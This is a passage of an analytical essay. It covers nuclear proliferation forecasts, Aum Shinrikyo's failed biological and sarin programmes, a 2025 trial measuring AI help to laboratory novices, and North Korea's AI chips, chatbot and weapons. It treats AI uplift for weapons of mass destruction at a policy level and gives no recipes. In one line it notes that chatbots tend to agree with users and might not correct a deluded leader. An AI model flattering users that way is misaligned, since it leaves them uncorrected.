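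Way and Weeks (2012) found that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader rather than a party or an army holds power, are markedly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such a ruler wants the bomb for his own safety and has few people around him who can say no. But personalist rule also makes the bomb harder to build. According to War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, personalist dictators weaken state institutions to prevent challenges to their rule, and then lack the institutions to run a complicated technical project.

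The political scientist Jacques Hymans counts seven states that launched dedicated bomb projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more states had launched projects by the time he wrote. Three of them succeeded, in about 17 years on average, six failed, and Iran's case was still open. Hymans explains the worse record entirely by management, blaming rulers who bully their scientists. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first run. Iraq spent ten years and a billion dollars without making any weapons-grade uranium.

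Hymans also thinks that foreign attacks can repair this damage. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, Saddam turned a vague ambition into a dedicated project and took his best nuclear scientist out of house arrest to lead it. For a while the scientists worked with patriotic energy. The risk of such a reaction adds to the drawbacks of preventive attack that Robert Johnson had listed for China.

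Later projects may also have gone worse because of export controls and because the early group included the richest and most scientifically advanced countries in the world. Hymans argues that export controls became serious only in the 1990s, too late to explain a slowdown that began around 1970. But the main suppliers started to coordinate their controls after India's test in 1974. Ten cases are too few to separate these causes.

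North Korea is an awkward case for Hymans's theory, since few governments are more coercive. He answers that its 2006 test nearly fizzled and that its 2009 test did not work properly either. But he goes too far when he concludes from the 2006 test that the country had no working weapon, because even a blast equal to several hundred tonnes of TNT would wreck a city centre. In 2017, North Korea exploded a device at least several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Poor management may have delayed the programme by years, but a government that does not mind the expense can keep trying.

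### Sixty years of forecasts

Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, made the best-known forecast. He told reporters on 21 March that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful" in securing a test ban, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, there were six in 1970 and, after India's test, seven in 1975. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States signed a partial test ban that August, and the NPT followed in 1968. Kennedy meant the forecast as a warning, and it may have helped to prevent the spread he feared.

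In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), Moeed Yusuf reviewed American intelligence estimates and published forecasts from 1946 to 2007 and found that they greatly overestimated how many states would get the bomb. There were nine nuclear powers when he wrote, but there would have been at least 19 if every state that forecasters had at some point ranked among the top suspects had built one. He blames a habit of assuming that states able to build a bomb wanted one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation once it had the means, but Sweden, West Germany and Japan soon had the means and chose not to build a bomb.

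In a February 1963 memo, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, named eight countries that might get the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so in that time, although India and South Africa followed later. The memo also rated how badly each country wanted the bomb, putting China first and Israel second, and these ratings predicted the outcome better than the list did. By 1966 intelligence analysts no longer placed any developed country among the most likely to build the bomb, and they named only India as likely to go ahead over the next several years.

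The list of expected nuclear states grew again after India's 1974 test. A year later the CIA named ten countries with both the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Pakistan and South Africa went on to build bombs. Some of the other eight, notably South Korea and Taiwan, gave up partly because of American pressure, so not all of those guesses were foolish. But the CIA left out Iraq and North Korea, which began building its plutonium reactor about four years later.

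Analysts first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors were shocked to find large, well-equipped nuclear plants that Iraq had hidden. Many people concluded that Iraq had been months from a bomb. Hymans calls this a myth because the plants were so badly run. In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never rebuilt it. The first mistake probably encouraged the second, since analysts who had once missed hidden plants were inclined to assume that there were more.

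The main errors, most of them from Yusuf and Hymans, fall into two kinds:

| Subject and date of forecast | What analysts expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | First test most likely in 1953 | Test within days of the estimate | Capability, too low |
| China, 1957 | Test after 1967 | Test in 1964 | Capability, too low |
| Sweden, West Germany, Japan, 1950s to 1970s | Bombs sooner or later | None built one | Intent, too high |
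| Iraq, before 1991 | No large secret programme | Large secret plants, badly run | Capability, too low |
| North Korea, 1990s | One or two finished bombs | A weak first test in 2006 | Capability, probably too high |
| India, before May 1998 | No open test | Five tests in three days | Intent, too low |
| Iraq, 2002 | A revived programme | No programme | Capability, too high |

Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated countries' capability, but their errors about intent mostly exaggerated the danger. Forecasts about Iran followed the same pattern. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have the bomb by 2000. Officials later moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015, but Iran had no bomb by any of these dates.

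The North Korean error came partly from a change in what American intelligence counted as having the bomb. As Hymans describes in a separate article, American intelligence in the 1980s asked whether North Korea would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, unsure that a test would ever come, it was crediting North Korea with actual weapons because the country seemed to have enough plutonium and the wish to make weapons from it. Prominent analysts with very different politics later thought that this presumed stockpile helped to explain why the United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and left North Korea alone. If they were right, the presumed stockpile helped to deter an American attack, even though North Korea may not yet have had a bomb.

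### Why good indicators raise false alarms

Statistical models of proliferation have their own problems. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, point out that most such studies aim to explain past programmes rather than predict new ones. A factor can be important to an explanation because it doubles a state's risk, even if that risk remains tiny. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, add that researchers often choose data sets for convenience, leave out prestige and the power of bureaucracies, and seldom check whether using other start and end dates for a programme would change their results. North Korea's programme, for example, could reasonably be dated from 1965, 1979 or 1986.

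The dates also matter for testing models. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, built a model and gave it data from past years to see whether it could "predict" what states then did. They checked its predictions against Singh and Way's categories, so a model that repeated a mistake in those categories would be scored as correct. The researchers acknowledged that their final models were not perfectly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not quite match how often things happened.

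Even a very good indicator of which states will seek the bomb would produce mostly false alarms, because so few states try. Hymans counts ten projects that began in the four decades after 1970, or between two and three per decade. Suppose that three of 180 states will start a project in the next ten years, and that an indicator flags 90 percent of those states and wrongly flags only 10 percent of the rest. On average it would flag 2.7 of the three and 17.7 of the other 177, so only 13 percent of the flagged states would start a project. If three in ten projects then succeed, a flagged state has about a 4 percent chance of building a bomb.

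Catching all three real cases would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 13 percent to about 14. Wrongly flagging 1 percent of innocent states instead of 10 percent would raise it to 60. Analysts therefore gain most from indicators that seldom point at innocent states, and many obvious indicators fail this test. The most obvious, a civil nuclear power programme, is one of them, as Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on how governments respond to them. An indicator that is wrong seven times in eight may be good enough for deciding where to send inspectors, but it is far too unreliable for deciding where to bomb.

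### Plutonium, chips and weights

The comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues draw between advanced chips and enriched uranium works for some purposes and fails for others:

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to get more | Run a reactor and extraction plant, or an enrichment plant | Buy from a few makers, or from smugglers | Copy a file |
| Ordinary uses | Few | Very many | Very many |
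| What outsiders can detect | Steam, waste, radioactive traces | Large orders, heavy power use, waste heat | Almost nothing |
| After use | Gone, if used in a bomb | Ready for the next job | Unchanged |

A large training run is the part of AI that most resembles Yongbyon, since it needs a big building and a great deal of electricity. But an inspector can't tell from air samples whether a data centre is training a powerful AI or a weather model. Model weights are even harder to track. An inspector can weigh plutonium and compare the total with the reactor's records, but a model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. AI also has no equivalent of an underground nuclear test, which seismographs detect within minutes. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects that technologies with civilian uses and digital formats,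 including AI, could spread more easily. He is writing about their effect on nuclear proliferation, which he thinks they neither help nor hinder on their own.

Demand for AI is also broader than demand for nuclear weapons. The nuclear forecasts failed mainly because most states that could have built a bomb did not want one. Almost every government wants capable AI, for tax collection and translation as much as for war, so reluctance will stop far fewer of them from acquiring it. Reluctance may still limit how many would use AI for mass killing, but having a general-purpose model does not show which governments would. There are also no past cases from which to estimate how often states that acquire AI will cause a catastrophe with it.

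Just as North Korea switched from plutonium to uranium, a government that cannot buy chips can rent or download a model, so closing one route may only lead it to use another. Bad management can ruin an attempt to train a leading model, as it ruined Iraq's centrifuges. Libya's crates of unassembled equipment are a weaker parallel, because a downloaded model needs no assembly, although it is still difficult to use one for something that also requires laboratories, skilled people and patience. Analysts who conclude from a country's chip count that it has dangerous AI would repeat the mistake of the early 1990s, when their predecessors concluded from North Korea's plutonium that it had a bomb. A low count would not be reassuring either, because the country might be using someone else's chips.

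## Aum Shinrikyo and the prospect of AI help for such groups

Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories, trained scientists, millions of dollars and several years in which the police mostly left it alone. Its leader wanted to bring about the end of the world. As far as anyone can tell, its biological weapons killed nobody, and its nerve gas killed just over 20 people in two main attacks. The fourth premise of the argument about AI is that fanatical actors with powerful AI will cause a catastrophe. Whether Aum's case supports that premise depends on how much of what the group lacked an AI model could have supplied.

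Most of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his team interviewed members of the cult in prison, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about the biological programme before. Japanese investigators had been more interested in the gas, because it had hurt people. The prisoners were recalling events from fifteen or more years earlier, and the study warns of gaps.

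### From yoga school to nerve gas

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded the group as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. As the group grew, Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that it was inevitable and only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek thinks the last change came after the parliamentary elections of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

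The killing had started by then. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret to avoid official attention. A few months later members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave the group. Then they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes. After that none of them could leave without risking a murder charge, and each crime seems to have made the next one easier.

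On 27 June 1994, Aum Shinrikyo members released sarin, a nerve agent, from a truck in a residential part of Matsumoto. Eight people died, one of them fourteen years later, and more than 500 were hurt. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes a newspaper column that puts the toll at 13 dead and 6,252 injured. Another victim died in 2020. Counts of the injured vary from about 1,000 to over 6,000, largely because many people who went to hospital had slight symptoms or none.

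Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example of a fanatical actor, carried out both attacks partly to protect itself, not simply to end the world. In Matsumoto it was trying to kill judges who were hearing a case against it, and in Tokyo it wanted, at least in part, to disrupt a police investigation. This is only mildly reassuring, because Danzig's team concluded that the cult's chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested.

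### What the police missed

The police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned the manufacture of poison gas. Aum's legal status as a religious organisation made the police even more cautious. In 1993 neighbours of one of Aum's buildings complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around them. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

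Yet the limited policing had a large effect. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that members were building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders expected a raid, so they dismantled their chemical and biological facilities and did not resume serious biological work until 1992. According to the study's summary, which Wittes reprinted, police pressure can badly disrupt a weapons programme even when it fails to deter it.

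The cult might have escaped that interruption in a state that sheltered it, or in territory without a working police force. But it would also have lost much of what made it dangerous. In Japan it could recruit science graduates and wealthy members, and buy from shops and factories that sold to anyone with money. An armed movement in a poor, isolated country has more freedom to build a laboratory but much less access to the scientists, money and equipment it would need.

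### Why the biological programme failed

The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and failed with both. In 1990 its members sprayed what they had made near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, and the authorities noticed nothing. The cult tried again in 1993. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, including members who exposed themselves by accident.

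The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor, but neither background had given them enough practice with bacteria. Bleek blames a shortage of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing a job, often alongside someone experienced, and find hard to write down. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, when presenting the study, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

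Secrecy made the shortage worse. The leaders did the most important work themselves, which reduced the risk of a leak but kept out anyone better qualified. They also avoided ordinary scientific suppliers because they feared the police would trace their orders. Asahara could order and fund a programme without argument, but he put people with poor judgement in charge. They went into mass production without evidence that their product was harmful. The leadership also bought land in Australia in the hope of mining uranium, and sent members to an archive in Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine.

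Correcting any one of these mistakes would probably not have been enough. Bleek thinks that a cult with effective material would still have struggled to produce it, spread it and avoid poisoning its own members. Suppose an attack has four stages and a group has a one-in-five chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is 1 in 625. Perfect advice on one stage raises that to 1 in 125, while advice that doubles the chance at every stage raises it to about 1 in 39. Modest help with every stage can therefore matter more than perfect help with one, and a general-purpose AI model is better suited than a textbook to providing such broad help.

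Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and he then relied more on gas. Danzig and his colleagues regard the cult's persistence as the most worrying part of the story. Accidents and failed attacks did not deter it, and they preceded or accompanied its successes, so a failed attack by a similar group may be a warning of a more effective one. Danzig compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty.

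### How rare such groups are

Many people have wished for the end of humanity. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres sorts those who might act on the wish into roughly four types: believers in a violent apocalypse, people who think it right to end all life in order to end suffering, radical environmentalists, and individuals with a personal hatred of humanity. Aum belongs to the first type. It is hard to name a group of any other type that has had this wish as well as money and laboratories. Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who wanted to bring down industrial society, worked alone and killed three people with bombs in 17 years.

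Biological attempts have also been rare. When Bleek wrote, he knew of only two efforts by non-state actors to make anthrax or any other biological weapon and spread it through the air, which were Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Other groups had smaller ambitions. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh gave 751 people in Oregon food poisoning to swing a county election, and nobody died. In the years after the Tokyo attack, prominent American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. These forecasts exaggerated the danger, as did most of those about states and the bomb.

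However, a short record is weak evidence about a rare event. One group like Aum in the roughly 40 years since its founding suggests a rate of one every 40 years. If such groups arise independently and at a steady rate, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 1,600 years to one every seven. The count may also be too low. Aum sprayed biological material in Tokyo, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and outsiders learned what the material was only because the cult later killed people with sarin. A similar group that failed and then gave up might never have been discovered.

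Torres's types describe motives, not how often people with those motives have the means to act on them. AI could give more of them the means. A lone extremist without a laboratory team might attempt something that used to require one, which is why Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to widen the pool of capable actors. Judging by the historical record, people of Torres's last three types would benefit most, because they have mostly acted alone.

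Leaders of states are a separate worry. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020) that unusually callous, manipulative, narcissistic or sadistic people have caused some of history's worst catastrophes once in power, and could do still more harm with advanced AI. Such a leader does not have to recruit scientists in secret, as Asahara did. But a malevolent ruler may be easier to deter than a fanatic, because he needs to stay alive to enjoy power and cruelty. Mao, one of the paper's examples, was careful not to let a border fight with the Soviet Union destroy him. Deterrence would not protect such a ruler's own population, who cannot threaten him.

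### What AI could have given Aum

AI advice would have helped Aum most with the conflict between staying secret and getting expert help. The group could not consult a bacteriologist without risking exposure. An AI model can adapt its answers to the problem at hand, as a human adviser would, without the user having to involve anyone else. Kempkey and colleagues single out this combination as the reason to expect more attempts and better plans. If a group uses a model hosted by a company, the company can read its questions, but a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no such record.

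Bad leadership would be harder for AI to fix. Asahara's scientists could have learned from a model that they had no reason to think their product worked. But they might not have asked, and he might not have listened, since he had surrounded himself with people who did not contradict him. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they might not correct a deluded leader.

It is least clear how far a model can replace hands-on skill. Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters gain practical knowledge in war zones that they could not get from AI, such as how to use a weapon while the other side is trying to stop them. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and say that human skill is what has spread from war zones so far.

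AI could also reduce the warning time. About five years passed between Aum's first biological attack and the arrests of its leaders, and every failure was a chance for somebody to notice. If AI helped a group learn faster and work with fewer people, the group would make fewer mistakes in public and have fewer potential informers.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, all with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped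 laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only instruction was safety training and four hours on how to use AI.

Participants used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main test was whether they completed the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did. Chance easily explains that difference. The AI group did better at keeping cells alive in culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

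Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 percent probability that the true effect is positive. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck, and more participants reached each of 21 of the 22 tracked steps with AI than without it.

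The trial's estimated uplift for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly lower than the 1.4 for a single typical task, with a similarly wide interval. This does not support multiplying 1.4 by itself for every stage of an attack, which would give nearly fourfold uplift over four stages. The final risk also depends on the starting chance. If a group of novices has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding without AI, even the top of the interval raises it only to about 2.6 in a thousand.

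How the participants used AI helps to explain the weak result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. The models often made mistakes on the task that involved genetic sequences, and novices could not tell. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture. The AI group lost some confidence in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while the group that worked without AI in the laboratory grew more confident that it would have helped.

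The trial was too small for its result to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds. The trial also left out some of the work at which Aum failed. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or combine the tasks into a single project. AI might help with some of this, so it is unclear whether leaving it out makes the estimate too high or too low.

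The trial's most serious limitation is its date. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that the best models could do. No comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 seems to have appeared. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to novices in mid-2025 and is not a limit on AI uplift in general.

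### What the developers report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Most of the Boston participants had about that level of education, and Opus 4 was among the models they used. Their results suggest that the precaution was not obviously necessary for novices at that time, but a precaution against a large harm can be sensible even if the trial's best estimate of 1.4 is right.

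By June 2026 Anthropic had made a stronger statement about a different kind of user. In the system card reporting its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible because a model might make a competent team much faster at producing a known agent without enabling it to invent a worse one.

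The June statement fits Aum much better than the trial does. The cult's leaders had money, buildings and some scientific training, so they were not novices. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that people who already know a field can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so AI may help them more than it helps beginners. Anthropic's judgement has its own weakness, because the company is assessing its own product. A developer can gain by making its model sound powerful, but also by keeping it below a threshold that would bring burdensome restrictions.

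The judgement about novel weapons mainly affects how bad the worst case could be. A group with Aum's aims could kill many people with existing agents, but the cult could not make or spread them. An attack that threatened a large share of humanity would probably require an agent that spreads by itself and that existing medicine handles badly. A trial to measure how much the newest models help with either kind of attack would need people with Aum's level of training, and would come uncomfortably close to practising an attack.

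## North Korea's work on AI

North Korea's hackers use AI routinely, and its army claims to have put AI into drones and missiles, but there is no public evidence that the country has trained a large model. Its rulers plainly want the technology, as the second premise of the argument requires. It is harder to say how much of it they can get, because almost everything known comes from research papers, exhibitions, state television and the traces hackers leave.

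None of this evidence is neutral. North Korean scientists publish what their government lets them publish, and state television promotes the country's achievements. AI companies and security firms know only about the hackers they catch. Many of the analyses come from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a Seoul think tank affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service. On 29 October 2026 that service told members of parliament that North Korea had created a body to oversee AI for defence (송, 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*). One of the members passed this on to reporters, so the claim reached the public third-hand.

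### Old chips and small models

In June 2026 Kim Min-jung of INSS published a study of papers that researchers at Kim Il Sung University and other state institutions had published in international journals since 2023. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026), on a Taiwanese news site, gives the fullest summary of the study. The papers covered neural networks, synthetic speech and the recognition of intonation, and they listed three American chips: Nvidia's Tesla P100, made for servers, its GeForce RTX 2070, made for video games, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, made for smartphones. All three came out between 2016 and 2018. Kim Min-jung concluded that North Korea is using old and consumer hardware to build task-specific AI that can recognise faces, imitate speech and follow moving objects in video. She thought the phone chip suggests that engineers have begun testing their models on small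 devices, a category that includes drones.

According to 세계일보's *국가안보전략연구원 "北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성"*, an earlier report by Kim Min-jung, from November 2025, traced the supply of such chips to Chinese brokers, shell companies in third countries and payments in cryptocurrency. Sanctions have not kept the chips out, since the RTX 2070 went on sale ten months after the United Nations Security Council banned the supply of computer parts to North Korea. But a traveller can carry a few gaming cards in a suitcase, not ten thousand server chips. Kim also warns that as the illegal market serving Chinese buyers grows, North Korea can more easily buy good chips from it, which is more worrying than the chips she found.

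Another INSS paper, from 26 November 2026, gives the best idea of the scale of this work. *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"* (박, 2026) reports the paper's finding that North Korean researchers trained their models on one to four Nvidia cards that were five to nine years old. The most advanced model the paper credits them with training themselves is a small one that helps to recognise handwriting. The paper estimates that training a chatbot from scratch on four such cards would take decades.

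A rough calculation also indicates that North Korea has enough computing power to adapt other people's models but not to train its own. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. A modest chatbot with 7 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. One of the North Korean papers used four Titan XP cards, which can together perform about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Training the chatbot on those cards would take more than fifty years, even if they ran continuously. By the same calculation, adapting a finished model of that size with another 100 million tokens of Korean text would take about a day, or several days in practice.

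The papers may understate what the country has, since the army and the hackers would not put their best chips in a university laboratory. A large cluster would be harder to hide. Ten thousand modern AI chips and their cooling draw more than ten megawatts, over twice what the reactor at Yongbyon was built to generate. The state could probably find that much electricity if Kim Jong Un insisted, so chips are likely to be the tighter limit. Training text is also scarce. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) lists the shortage of data from the country's closed computer network among the structural limits on its AI, along with energy and hardware.

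Skill seems less scarce than any of these. Choe Hyun-gyu, who studies North Korean science at a South Korean state institute, told a conference in May 2026 that people are wrong to assume the country cannot develop AI. He pointed to its strength in mathematics and to a program for the board game Go that won several world championships after the North began developing it in the 1990s. Some of the people who led that work now seem to be in defence research. In 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026), he calls North Korea a "resource-constrained fast follower" that imports foreign open-source models, makes them smaller and uses them. He also says that the country's claims need checking, including one that AI has cut errors in its weather forecasts by 20 to 30 percent.

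*Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts only 161 North Korean AI papers published between 2017 and 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States. The count excludes North Korea's domestic journals, which contain some of the most revealing work. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a January 2024 survey by the Washington-based publication 38 North, describes a 2022 article from one such journal about a simulated battle. The article used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error as it collects points. The program earned points for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. Someone with the lead author's name had also written papers between 2018 and 2020 with Chinese scientists, one of whom was from a telecommunications company now under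 US financial restrictions.

The same survey points out a gap in the sanctions, which were written mainly for physical goods. A researcher with a borrowed identity could rent time on advanced chips from a cloud computing company without any chip crossing a border. If North Koreans do this, the old graphics cards listed in their papers are a poor guide to the hardware they can use. There is no public sign that they have done it on the scale a large model would need, and a customer who rented thousands of chips for months would attract attention.

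### The Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea showed its first chatbot, "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", at a national technology exhibition in Pyongyang between 19 and 30 October 2026. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute made it with Phurunhanul, a company that also sells smartphones. The chatbot answers questions in Korean and English. Above the display was a banner for a generative AI model of "our style", a phrase that in North Korea usually means home-made.

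New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that 38 North doubts that. 38 North thinks the developers most likely designed the interface themselves and put a foreign open-weight model behind it, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Part of the evidence is an on-screen warning to ask only about science and technology and to avoid political and "uncultured" questions. The warning would hardly be necessary if the model knew only science. The program also sorts each question into a category before answering, which would let it block unwanted subjects.

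INSS reached the same conclusion and explained the precautions. Foreign models have learned from South Korean web pages, and further training on North Korean text does not erase what they learned. A filter keeps that knowledge from North Korean users. INSS admits that the filter does not prove the model is foreign, since developers might add the same filter to one they had trained themselves. The hardware is better evidence, because a group with four old graphics cards would need half a century to train a modest chatbot, whereas some open-weight models run on an ordinary PC. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists other ways the developers might have built the chatbot, including a system that looks up answers in approved documents, but most of these would also start from someone else's model.

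North Korea's chatbot, 지혜의 샘 ("Spring of Wisdom"), may not be very good. On 17 November, state television showed it answering a question about generating electricity from natural sources, but 세계일보's *북한, AI 챗봇 '지혜의 샘' 공개…"사회·정치 질문 말라"* notes that nobody could see how it handles a political question. It was not on the exhibition's list of the ten best products, which INSS takes as a hint that it is unfinished. INSS expects the government to give it to schools and universities, mostly for science and engineering.

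North Korea's public chatbot came almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That gap is a poor measure of the country's technical lag, because it includes the time the government took to decide that its citizens could safely use a chatbot, and the underlying model could be much more recent than the original ChatGPT. 38 North thinks the lack of large data centres could hold back the deployment of the most advanced models. That would limit a service with a million users much more than one used by a few dozen weapons engineers. INSS concludes that the governments enforcing sanctions have concentrated on keeping out chips, while no export control covers a model that anyone can download.

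### Drones, missiles and Russian help

The ruling party made AI drones a priority at its congress in February 2026, and its five-year defence plan includes unmanned attack weapons that carry AI. On 18 February, at a ceremony for 50 rocket launchers that can fire short-range ballistic missiles, Kim Jong Un said that the weapon used AI to improve its accuracy, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). In May, state media announced a test of an AI-guided cruise missile. The Independent's *North Korea 'admits using artificial intelligence' in new missile test* (2026) presents this as the first reported use of AI in the country's missiles, although Kim Jong Un had said three months earlier that the rocket launcher used AI. In October the army demonstrated drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. Kim Sang-bae, who teaches international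 relations at Seoul National University, writes in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that these weapons used lightweight AI models.

These announcements do not reveal what the AI does. American cruise missiles compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, and a government could call that AI today to sound modern. The drones are a little easier to judge because state media have released clear footage of them striking mock-ups of American armoured vehicles. A South Korean lawmaker on the parliamentary defence committee thinks they "likely have rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*. The chips in the research papers could easily handle that. A mock-up on a test range is also much easier to recognise than a moving, camouflaged vehicle. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber,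 Economic, and Military Domains*, a second survey published in February 2026, describes some of the military work as in its early stages.

Russia can help North Korea with the part it cannot practise at home. Drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link to jamming, and one that recognises its target can carry on without the link. North Korean troops have fought for Russia, so their commanders have seen this. Kim Sang-bae cites a report by a group of governments that monitor the sanctions, which found that Russia had supplied North Korea with air defence and electronic warfare equipment since November 2024. He also says two American research institutes have suggested that North Koreans sent to Russia's drone factory at Yelabuga could learn to mass-produce long-range drones, though analysts have not seen this happen.

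Help with AI research is harder to find. The treaty that North Korea and Russia signed in June 2024 lists AI among the fields in which they will cooperate. Kim Kwang Hyok, who runs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, said in 2025 that it was sending students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere. But he also complained that cooperation on AI "faces significant obstacles" because of sanctions, according to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025). Russia is also short of advanced chips, the most important ingredient. Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, expects it to offer mathematicians but not chips, because it has to import those itself, according to RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*. China would be a far more useful partner for training models. Kim Sang-bae thinks North Korea could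 gain access to Chinese AI with military uses through joint research and exchanges of scientists.

### Hackers and hired programmers

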